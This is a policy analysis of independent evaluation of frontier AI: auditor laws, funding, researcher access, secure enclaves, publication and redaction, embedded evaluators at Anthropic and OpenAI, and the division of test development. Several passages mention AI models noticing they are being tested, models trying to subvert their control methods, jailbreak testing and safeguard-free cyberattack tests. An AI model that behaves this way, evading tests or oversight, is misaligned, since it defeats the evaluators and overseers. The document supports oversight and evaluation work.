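California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Organisations that want official status must show expertise, independence and documented methods. The law is under 1,700 words long and leaves many details for the agency to decide. A second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Auditors must register by 2029. California could have a list of approved evaluators with few clients, unless customers, insurers or another law give developers a reason to use them.

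Illinois has created demand for independent AI auditors without naming anyone to approve them. Its law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each developer must retain an independent third party to audit its compliance every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also has rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

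A compliance audit is narrower than a fresh test of a model. In Illinois, developers write their own plans for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, so an auditor could find that a company had followed its plan even if the plan was weak. The auditor must be competent and financially independent, but the developer still chooses and pays it. The independence rule presumably excludes auditors who own shares in the developer, but it cannot remove their interest in being hired again the next year.

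According to Carahsoft, Illinois can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can seek these fines. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so developers may well worry more about public embarrassment.

Connecticut instead offers companies an incentive. Approved evaluators will assess AI systems against state standards, and a company that passes can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, according to Kalkar and colleagues. This benefit may attract companies that expect lawsuits, but it also makes a lenient evaluator more valuable to them, so the state will need to recheck some of the evaluators' work.

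Kalkar and colleagues' survey of the laws mentions no pooled fund in any of the three states. Illinois could get part of the benefit with a short amendment. Its emergency management agency, which will receive developers' incident reports from January 2027, could keep a list of qualified auditors and assign one to each developer at random. The developer would still pay for the audit, as British banks do for skilled person reviews.

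New York put its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which recovers its running costs from the banks and insurers it supervises. Charging AI developers the same way would fit the department's usual practice, but the money would pay for officials and would not make private evaluators more independent.

Congress is considering national rules. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department. A separate discussion draft from June would give US CAISI a new power to license evaluators, protect those evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, and override some state laws on AI. Either proposal would create much more work for private evaluators.

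### Cost, capture and staff

A pooled fund would be expensive for an evaluator but cheap for the industry. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Stein and colleagues estimate that an evaluation needs up to a dozen people for each of five threats, or up to sixty people in total. If six developers kept to that release schedule and each model needed sixty people for two months, each evaluation would take ten person-years. At $250,000 a year per person, including overheads, evaluating 36 models would cost $90 million a year. Repeating a fifth of the evaluations would add $18 million, and methods, training, reporting and administration would add perhaps another $20 million.

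The $128 million total is about 0.5% of the $25 billion in industry revenue that Stein and colleagues assumed, and revenue has grown a great deal since. If fees followed market share, a developer with a quarter of the market would pay $32 million. A start-up with one risky model and few customers could not afford an equal share of the bill, which is a good argument for a sliding scale. But if fees were based only on revenue, a small company with a dangerous model would pay almost nothing for a lot of work.

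The companies that finance the fund might also capture it, so that the people who run it gradually come to serve industry. The FDA's experience gives some reason for concern. Congress renews the agency's drug fees every five years, after the agency negotiates with industry, and the agreements include deadlines for reviewing applications. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The pressure for speed may have affected the quality of the reviews, even though the companies had not bought any particular approval.

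An AI fund would face the same pressure, especially if developers could argue that slow evaluators were helping foreign rivals. Legislators could set the fees for ten years at a time and keep deadlines out of the negotiations over money. Politicians could also capture the fund, since a minister who appoints the allocation committee could favour evaluators who rarely cause trouble.

Paying evaluators from a neutral fund does little about personal ties. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by Miranda Bogen and others which found that evaluators and developers' staff often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. An evaluator paid by the fund may still hope to work at the company one day, or may overlook a danger that nobody in her circle takes seriously. A waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have examined would help with the first problem,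 and bringing in people from other fields, such as hospital safety or fraud investigation, would help with the second.

The shortage of evaluators is the most immediate obstacle. In the example above, evaluating six developers would occupy 360 people for a full year, even if no test were repeated. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the non-profits and government institutes in this field employ roughly that many people in total. If only two organisations can run a good virology test, and one of them helped the developer build its safeguards, the committee can choose only the other.

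Kalkar and colleagues propose professional certificates, training and tests of evaluators' skill, with some tests hidden among ordinary assignments. These measures would take years to produce enough qualified evaluators. If a law required full evaluations before then, developers would either wait months for a qualified team or get a quick check from an unqualified one.

A government could start with the repeat tests. For a few years, developers would still hire their own evaluators and would also pay a smaller fee for an independent team to redo a random fifth of the work. On the figures above, this would cost about $18 million a year and need around 70 people. Every evaluator would know that someone might check its results, and before building anything larger, the government would learn how often those results were wrong.

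## What outside researchers may see and publish

An evaluator with secure funding still needs access to a model and permission to publish the results. The developer of an unreleased model usually controls both. It has some good reasons to be careful, because a rival could copy its training methods and a criminal could exploit a published weakness. Some tests also depend on classified information, which only cleared staff may see.

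Academics, by contrast, need publications to get jobs and promotions, and doctoral students have to submit a thesis that examiners can read. Many researchers also work outside their own country. In recent years, more than half of new American doctorates in computer science have gone to people on temporary visas, so a professor who agreed that only citizens could see the data might have to exclude most of her group.

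Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign student can count as an export and require a licence, even on an American campus. The rules exempt research that the university is free to publish, but the university can lose this exemption if it gives a sponsor a veto over publication. The project may then need a licence before foreign students can work on it. The university does not lose the exemption by letting the sponsor check a draft for the sponsor's own trade secrets.

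### What each level of access permits

Anyone with an account can do black-box testing, which means sending requests to a released model and studying its answers. This is enough to look for jailbreaks or measure bias, and skilled researchers can sometimes learn much more. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind discussed attacks that made a model reveal personal information from its training data. But a black-box tester may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter, or whether the company changed the system between tests.

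With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine the internal workings (white-box access), retrain the model and remove its safeguards without the developer's cooperation, which they would need for a closed model. US CAISI evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no company involvement in METR's tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models, but it lists partnerships for the tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

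Testing a closed model before its release requires a partnership with the company that developed it, like the three in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Early access lets testers find a danger while the company can still delay the release.

Some questions require material that customers never see. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models, including the raw "chains of thought" that a model writes while working through a problem. An evaluator can search this text for signs that the model noticed it was being tested. Access to documents is narrower. METR could judge the argument and evidence in Anthropic's unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, but it could not get new measurements by reading it.

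The deepest access resembles an employee's. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. It also argued that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. An outsider can check this only by seeing the monitoring records and talking to staff. Six people from Apollo are now doing this at OpenAI.

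The developer does not hold all the useful evidence. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish "upstream" information about how a company built a model from "downstream" information about how people use it, such as complaints, incident records and operating logs. A hospital or bank may hold the downstream information, but often nobody has collected it. A sociologist studying how nurses respond to an AI system's mistakes would learn more from six months on a ward than from the model's internal workings.

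### How a public body can pass access on

An institute with early access to a model can share it with outside researchers only if its agreement with the developer allows this, so it should ask before signing. It could negotiate the right to bring in a certain number of researchers and let the developer object to an individual only for a stated reason, such as a job with a competitor. In the European Union, it could also cite the code of practice for general-purpose models. Companies that sign the code must ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

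Public bodies sometimes have too little access themselves to share with outsiders. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data about its own automated system. The agency did not give the state auditor complete, credible and timely data, which hampered the audits. A government that buys AI systems should therefore write auditors' access into the purchase contract.

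Officials can vet named individuals before showing them classified material. Vetting suits a senior academic who will advise for years but works badly for a laboratory whose members change every autumn. US CAISI avoids part of this problem because NIST has it lead unclassified evaluations. Researchers without clearance could in principle join these, though they would still have to protect companies' secrets.

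A secure research environment is a computer system in which approved researchers can analyse sensitive records but cannot take copies away. It controls the data more than the person. Britain's Office for National Statistics has run one for years. Its staff approve the researcher and the project, and check every table or chart before it leaves the system. An AI institute could do the same with records of dangerous conversations or the results of biology tests. A doctoral student could then publish that a safeguard failed in, say, 4% of cases without releasing the prompts that defeated it.

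On-site work is stricter because the researcher has to use the host's rooms and equipment. This makes copying harder and lets the researcher question the engineers, but it is impractical for someone who teaches three days a week in another city.

Testers have to keep their questions secret so that they don't end up in models' training data. In July 2026, NIST announced a "sequestered testbed", a closed environment for volunteer testing where it can run models on data their developers have not seen. This keeps the data secret, but developers have to trust NIST with their models.

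### Querying data without seeing it

US CAISI's March 2026 research agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined aims to protect both the developer's secrets and the tester's. The partners plan to use PySyft, OpenMined's free software, and NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards, including standards for measuring AI's effects on productivity.

OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how such a system works:

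- The owner publishes mock data with the same structure as the real data but invented contents.
- The researcher writes a program and tries it on the mock data.
- The owner reviews the program and the rules for its use, then approves or rejects it.
- The software runs the approved program on the real data and sends back only the result.

If both sides have secrets, they can run the program in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The hardware signs a record of what it is running, so each side can check that nobody has changed the software.

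Trask and colleagues tested this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI, using GPT-2, an old model, and five rows of a biology dataset as harmless stand-ins. The process took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the program took just over one minute, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. At that rate, a researcher who needed approval for forty different queries would spend almost 19 hours getting them run, with everyone involved on the call.

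In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a "double-blind" evaluation of one of its commercial models by Singapore AISI and AVERI, the auditing organisation that Miles Brundage leads. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. This was a real advance, although the model was small and well behind the frontier by then.

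OpenMined did not name US CAISI among the participants, and the CRADA does not appear to have produced any published results by early December 2026, though eight months is a short time for a research agreement. The better evidence for the method so far comes from Singapore, Google DeepMind and AVERI.

The method has limits that better engineering will not entirely remove. The answers themselves can reveal secrets. For example, if a researcher asks how many users in a group watched extremist videos, then asks again with one user left out, the difference between the answers reveals whether that person watched them. Differential privacy, a technique that adds a small random error to each answer, can hide the difference but makes the answers less accurate. OpenMined used it when four outside researchers queried data from Dailymotion and LinkedIn, according to *Privacy-preserving third-party audits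 on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*. The approval step also makes it hard for researchers to follow a hunch, which matters because many of the worst failures in AI models were found when somebody tried something odd.

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries updated Singapore's statement of AI safety research priorities in July 2026. They saw a solid academic consensus that deeper access allows better scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can provide that access with limited loss of security. They also found a gap between what is technically possible and what companies use. They listed how much access each kind of evaluation needs as an open problem.

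### Publication terms in grants and contracts

British grant terms are fairly generous to authors. Under the government's model grant agreement, the recipient owns what it creates and the department gets a free licence to use it. The recipient must keep the department's confidential information secret. A UK AISI grant holder can therefore normally publish her own findings, but not, for example, what an institute scientist told her in confidence about how an unreleased model behaved.

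Contracts can be much stricter. Under a standard clause in American defence contracts, the contractor "shall not release to anyone outside the Contractor's organization any unclassified information" about the work without written approval. The clause exempts work that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research, the kind scientists ordinarily publish. A university has to negotiate this exemption before it signs, because if it asks afterwards, the officer alone decides.

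Some universities refuse secret research. Stanford's policy calls for "freedom of access by all interested persons" to a project's data, methods and results. A sponsor may review a paper before publication and comment on it, but the review should generally delay publication by no more than 90 days, and the sponsor may not use it to block publication. UK AISI funds several projects at Stanford, so this policy could limit what the institute can ask of them. MIT does its classified work off campus, at Lincoln Laboratory.

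The thirty-day review in NIST's CRADA template is a reasonable model for a safety grant. The institute could use the time to identify details that would help an attacker, and the agreement could let the author disclose that details had been removed. However, an American university might lose its exemption from export controls if the institute had the power to remove them. For a project likely to produce hazardous findings, the institute could exclude the hazardous experiments from the grant and fund only the work that the university can publish in full.

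### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to "embed" independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given such access to a team from METR, which takes no payment for its assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

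Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the arrangement as a substitute for full publication. The company argues that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing and training. Outsiders would therefore study the information and publish "reasoned conclusions" about the risks. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company could not veto the conclusions but kept the right to redact non-public information.

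In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

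The redactions did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But it thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, a statement that a developer with a veto might well have removed.

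The loss of evidence still matters because METR found that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers could more safely have relied on METR's summary if the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction. A second team might well interpret the same evidence differently, but it cannot examine that evidence in the published version.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project to investigate whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them under control. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable", and Apollo may explain how each redaction affects its conclusions.

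The rule on interviews is more restrictive. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that the monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo would have to find the logs or get OpenAI's confirmation before publishing that. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from publication of an employee's mistake, but it also gives the company considerable control over evidence that exists only in people's memories.

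Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that their access fell short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September. For example, METR's first assessment covers a single training run, though it is OpenAI's largest of its type. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which seemed to Mowshowitz a lot like contract work.

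Both companies granted this access voluntarily and could decline to renew it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. UK AISI has been in a weaker position than METR in at least one respect, since Anthropic reportedly withheld a model from UK AISI in the same month that it promised to embed outside evaluators.

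### Secrecy and dangerous results

Critics of secrecy think an outside review has little value if nobody else can check it. Kalkar and colleagues quote a report for Virginia's legislature, which calls an evaluation "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them" if the evaluator sees only what the developer chooses to show. They also cite Reuters' reporting on a dispute within the industry over how much of the findings to publish. A company can gain public trust from the evaluator's name while withholding the facts others would need to judge whether it deserves that trust.

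Supporters of restrictions point out that a safety paper can also help people who want to cause harm. In 2011, two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The US government's biosecurity advisers asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details, and the Dutch government made one of the scientists, Ron Fouchier, get an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad. The advisers wanted legitimate scientists to get the missing details privately, but officials could not set up a practical system for this. In March 2012 the advisers reversed their position after seeing revised versions, and both papers had appeared in full by June.

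A paper that contains a working jailbreak may help thousands of people misuse an AI model before the developer can block it. Software security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish, and the same delay could work for a closed model. It helps much less with an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Anthropic said it made its redactions mainly because the information could help other developers. That could be a safety concern if it sped up a dangerous race, but any company would give the same reason for protecting a trade secret. Evaluators should label each redaction as hazardous or commercial, and someone other than the company should decide the doubtful cases. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority that would make binding decisions in disputes over access. They would also let an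 evaluator report that there was too little evidence to reach a finding, so that a company could not pass by withholding information.

One proposal is to publish evaluation results in tiers. The company and the body that approves evaluators would get the full report. So would a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. A business using the model would see the findings relevant to its own use. Researchers who validate tests and write standards would get anonymized results combined from many evaluations, and the public would get a statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limitations. This is sensible for hazardous details, but academics outside those groups would still have too little information to reproduce a result. Giving a few of them access to the full report in a secure environment would help.

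In November 2026, The Information reported that the Trump administration was refusing to release information on its framework for testing AI models. Officials have a good case for hiding the test questions and any classified findings, but a much weaker one for hiding basic procedures, such as which models the framework covers and who sees the results. Without those details, outside researchers cannot tell whether the tests are any good, and developers have to guess what the government expects.

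### Legal protection and a right to data

Researchers who probe a released model for weaknesses without the company's permission can break its terms of use, and the company may close their accounts or threaten to sue. In 2024, academics proposed a "safe harbour", under which companies would promise not to punish anyone who tests in good faith and follows rules on privacy and disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also recommended clear safe harbours.

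Existing protections were mostly designed for computer security. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. But someone who studies discrimination or harmful answers may not count as a security researcher, as Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council pointed out at the workshop Stanford HAI described. In October 2024, US officials also declined to create a copyright exemption for such work on AI. The draft bill in Congress would protect only federally licensed evaluators from most lawsuits, so it would do little for a doctoral student.

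A safe harbour protects researchers who already have something to test, but it does not oblige a company to give them anything. The European Union's Digital Services Act does oblige large online platforms to give researchers data. Under Article 40, researchers apply to a national regulator and must show that they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure, and need it to study risks to society. If the regulator approves, it sends the request to the platform, which has 15 days to ask for changes on the grounds that it lacks the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. A platform that asks for changes must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides whether to accept it.

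European law also requires researchers to promise, as a condition of access, to publish their results free of charge. Confidential data can still be protected, because the Act allows "data vaults" that restrict copying. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted publicly visible data under a related rule.

Earlier pilots suggest that the technology can support this system. In 2023, OpenMined and the video platform Dailymotion let outside researchers study confidential data on what the platform's users saw, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025). A similar right for AI could let a vetted university team ask a regulator for a developer's incident records or supervised access to a model. The EU's AI Act gives academics no such right, so a professor who wants to study an unreleased model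 still has to ask the company or be appointed by the Commission.

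## Which work to keep and which to send out

An official commissioning several tests has to choose a team for each one separately, because the best team for a study of laboratory novices may be the wrong one for a cyberattack test. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework for these decisions. It covers developing a test, which includes working out how harm might happen, writing the tasks and setting the scoring rules.

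They compare four ways of developing a test:

- An AI safety institute does all the work. It can use classified information and stay independent of the companies, but the work is expensive and gives outside evaluators no practice.
- An institute works with experts it has hired. It gains specialised knowledge and can still use classified material, but it has to coordinate two teams.
- An institute or a company funds outsiders to work on their own. Several groups can try unusual methods and repeat one another's tests, but officials see less of the work and may miss mistakes.
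- An AI company develops the test. It has the expertise and the model, and the government pays little, but the company benefits if the test makes its model look safe.

Thurnherr and colleagues list eight numbered criteria, though their abstract mentions nine. Four concern the risk: how rare the necessary expertise is, how secret the information is, how urgently officials need the test, and whether the test's developers have good reason to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily somebody else can check that the test works. Their worked examples also consider how uncertain the risk is, which has no heading and may be the ninth criterion.

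Officials first consider who can develop the test, which depends mostly on expertise, clearance, access and money. They then consider which of these candidates are fast enough and independent enough. If a candidate has a conflict of interest, officials also need to know whether they could detect a faulty test and how long that would take. A badly written test of dangerous knowledge is particularly hard to detect, because the model fails it and looks safe.

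### Three worked examples

Thurnherr and colleagues would keep in government the work of testing whether a model can give detailed instructions for making an advanced biological weapon. The testers would have close to full access to the model and would try to break its safeguards. The deciding reason is secrecy. A developer could give a university deep access to its model but could not give it classified information about pathogens. Some contractors have security clearance, but in some fields governments do not share the most sensitive material with private firms.

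Scientists can often write safety tests from public sources, so a government could write only the classified questions itself and buy the rest. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that evaluators can test for much of the biological risk without a security clearance, for example by measuring how well a model troubleshoots laboratory methods. The European Commission has also hired outside specialists to write its private tests for weapons risks.

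The second example, also about biological weapons, is a study that would measure whether a model helps novices by giving them information that is already public. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that governments fund several outside bodies to develop the study, and perhaps also require AI companies to develop tests that others can verify. The information is not secret, so universities and non-profits can do the work. Several teams are better than one because a model could help a novice in many ways, and a single team would probably overlook some.

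A tight deadline would reverse this answer, since urgent work should go to whoever is quickest. A plan to release the model's weights might reverse it too. Once the weights were public, criminals could retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Testers would therefore need a version they could alter in the same way, and the developer might trust only a government institute with it.

Thurnherr and colleagues assume that such studies are fairly cheap. UK AISI's contract with Prolific works out at about £80,000 to £125,000 a study, which suggests they are right about online studies. A laboratory study would cost much more.

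The last example is a black-box test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, which they would also fund outside bodies to run. Many security experts work outside government, and much of the information is public. The deciding factor is that a tester could learn enough by sending ordinary requests to the model. Bommasani and colleagues add that thousands of people are willing to look for risks in AI models, far more than a company could employ. The recommendation would change if ordinary requests stopped revealing what a model could do.

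### Cyber testing after 2026

An outsider testing the strongest closed models through an ordinary account would now learn mainly how well the safeguards work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing the safeguards is useful, but it does not show what a model could do for someone who got past them or stole the weights.

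UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests in which the models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, attacked Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real company might be harder to break into. Even so, the change was fast, since no model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April (UK AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

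UK AISI developed its Zero Energy cyber range with a contractor, the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Ready-made ranges had not suited the institute because, as Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, many of them train people to exploit one weakness at a time, whereas attacking a real company takes open-ended exploration. He thought good ranges were rare partly because the people who could build them were busy defending real networks. This shortage of skilled people is a reason to contract the work out.

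Outside evaluators can still do valuable cyber testing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, while UK AISI saw the same model break into a hardened network repeatedly. The two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened". A government that had paid for only one of the tests would not have known about the apparent disagreement.

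For the strongest closed models, a government should therefore build the main cyber tests itself, with contractors, and obtain versions of the models without safeguards. It can still fund outsiders to attack the safeguards of released models and to study open-weight models in any way they like. A university could also measure a closed model's full abilities if the developer gave it the version that UK AISI received.

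### Cost and speed

The options differ widely in how long they take and what officials get for their money. The examples in the table come from British and European practice, except for the expert review figures, which are illustrative.

| Option | Example of cost | Time to a first result | Time to answer a follow-up question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's own staff | £66 million a year for all of UK AISI's work | Days if a test exists; months if staff must build one | Days |
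| Contract | £195,434 for early cyber tests; £5 million for a series of studies | Weeks to five months to sign, then the work itself | Days or weeks, if the contract allows for it |
| University grant | About £450,000 | About 17 months from the application deadline, for a one-year project | Often another application |
| Expert review | £35,000 for five people for ten days | About two weeks | Days |
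| AI company | Little public money | Often before release | Up to the company, unless a law applies |

Running a test can account for little of its total cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median break-in used $168 of computing, but UK AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. If a network like this cost £1 million, testing one model on it would cost £1 million, and testing ten would cost £100,000 each. A test also loses value once the best models always pass it, because it can no longer show which of them is more capable. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. Officials who budget for a test should therefore also budget for its replacement.

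### How a small regulator might spend £20 million

The following budget is invented. A small regulator has £20 million a year, and the law lets it demand access to new models from the country's one frontier developer before release. Each of the other two columns changes one fact.

| | One frontier developer | No frontier developer | Two weeks to judge each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core staff | £8 million | £6.5 million | £10 million |
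| University grants | £3 million | £5.5 million | £1 million |
| Contracts | £5 million | £4 million | £4.5 million |
| Expert review | £0.5 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| Secure access and computing | £3.5 million | £3 million | £3.5 million |

£8 million pays for fifty staff at £160,000 each, including overheads. About thirty of them could be technical, roughly in proportion to UK AISI's staff and funding. The technical staff would do the classified and urgent tests and check what contractors deliver. With fewer technical staff, the regulator would soon struggle to act as an intelligent customer.

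The £3 million for grants would support ten university groups at £300,000 a year each. The regulator should promise the money for three years and choose questions that do not depend on one version of a model, such as how to measure very rare failures.

The regulator could spend £1.5 million of its contract money on a simulated network for cyber tests, £1.25 million on ten online studies of novices, and £1.25 million on chemistry and biology questions. The remaining £1 million would pay for urgent work under contracts signed in advance.

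Three specialists on call would cost £126,000 a year, and ten larger reviews at £35,000 each would bring the total for expert review to £476,000. The remaining £3.5 million would go on isolated computers, security vetting and a secure research environment for academics. A compulsory fee on the developer could recover part of the budget, provided the developer had no say in how the regulator spent it.

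In a country without a frontier developer, the regulator would have access to fewer unreleased models. It could learn more by studying how foreign systems perform in local languages, hospitals and banks, so it would spend more of its money on university research. It would also spend more on experts to review the evidence that foreign developers and institutes publish. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with frontier companies might run the most critical evaluations on behalf of others.

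That arrangement would save money but leave the country dependent on somebody else's tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record that it ran any models. Poverty does not fully explain this division of work, since there is no record that Canada ran any models either. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which Kenya had contributed.

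In the African projects, teams that designed a test but did not control the computing, data or access behind it never had more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Still, staff who cannot run a model cannot investigate a suspicious score, so the budget for a country without a developer cuts computing by only £0.5 million. Some useful work needs very little computing. Sunbird AI in Uganda needed only about 20 hours on AI chips for a study of speech recognition.

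If the regulator had to judge each model within two weeks, it would cut its grants to £1 million, just enough to keep a few groups working on better methods. It would hire about twelve more people and pay contractors to be available at short notice. That would still not be enough for a full evaluation, because sixty-two people provide only about 2.4 person-years of work in two weeks, and the earlier estimate for testing one model against five threats was ten person-years. The regulator would have to choose one or two threats and have the tests ready in advance. UK AISI was able to test GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from 10 to 13 November, because it had already built Zero Energy.

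### Problems with the framework

Thurnherr and colleagues give their criteria no weights, and they accept that the framework is not detailed enough to settle every case. This leaves officials a lot of discretion, and an official who already preferred one option could choose weights that favour it. Suppose that, for a particular test, an institute scores 9 out of 10 for speed and 4 for expertise, while a university scores 3 and 9. With equal weights, the institute wins by 13 points to 12. If expertise counts double, the university wins by 21 to 17.

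A good rule would treat clearance and serious conflicts of interest as pass or fail, and have officials publish the weights for all other tests before they know who the candidates are. Those weights would need to vary with the work, because speed is vital for a model that comes out next week but unimportant for a five-year research question.

Clíodhna Ní Ghuidhir of Apollo Research and Seth Donoughe of SecureBio helped write the framework, and both organisations develop evaluations, so they could gain from it. Another contributor, Oliver Sourbut, worked at UK AISI. The framework would send the work in two of its three examples to funded outsiders. It also suggests that governments consider taking on outside evaluators' legal liability for a while, to reduce the risk for new organisations entering the field. SecureBio later joined the group that won the European contract for weapons tests.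 A finance ministry should get a second opinion from somebody who does not sell evaluations, although these interests do not make the framework's reasoning wrong, and practitioners know things about testing that civil servants do not.

The framework's agreement with the criticality study is weak evidence for either, because Robert Trager, Merlin Stein and Amin Oueslati worked on both.

A more practical difficulty is that the people who judge a test's results may not know everything its writers know. Thurnherr and colleagues recognise that interpreting a result can require detailed knowledge of how the test was developed. After the setup error in Zero Energy, for example, an engineer who had built the network could probably estimate how much the extra access had helped the models, but a panel that saw only "11 out of 11" could not.

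Simple scores leave out useful information. Ghanem described how UK AISI's staff read the logs of failed attempts to see how far a model got and where it became stuck. They also set aside time for experts to try whatever occurs to them, since a new model may have abilities that no existing test covers. If a government has a university develop its tests, it should require full documentation and pay the designers to attend when officials interpret the results, though the designers need not have a vote on the conclusion.

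### Later proposals

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop summary, describes a different division of work. Some participants wanted developers to produce at least the basic risk models, which set out how a system could cause harm, and outside evaluators to challenge or extend them with independent information. This change is sensible because the developer knows its own system best and outsiders can concentrate on what it has missed.

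The same document includes the rule that no organisation should provide services to a developer and later audit it. The rule would be hard to follow in such a small field. Irregular, for instance, has worked for OpenAI and has assessed GPT-6 Astra. A government could start by applying the rule only to the model an evaluator had helped with.

Kalkar and colleagues would base the decision to evaluate a system on how people use it. The same model might need an independent evaluation when an employer uses it to screen job applicants, but not when someone uses it to draft emails. They also want lawmakers to decide which risks justify an evaluation, so that evaluators cannot create their own work. A regulator that followed this advice would move some of its £20 million from testing models to studying employers, hospitals and banks. That makes sense for everyday harms, but a test in one hospital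 would reveal little about whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

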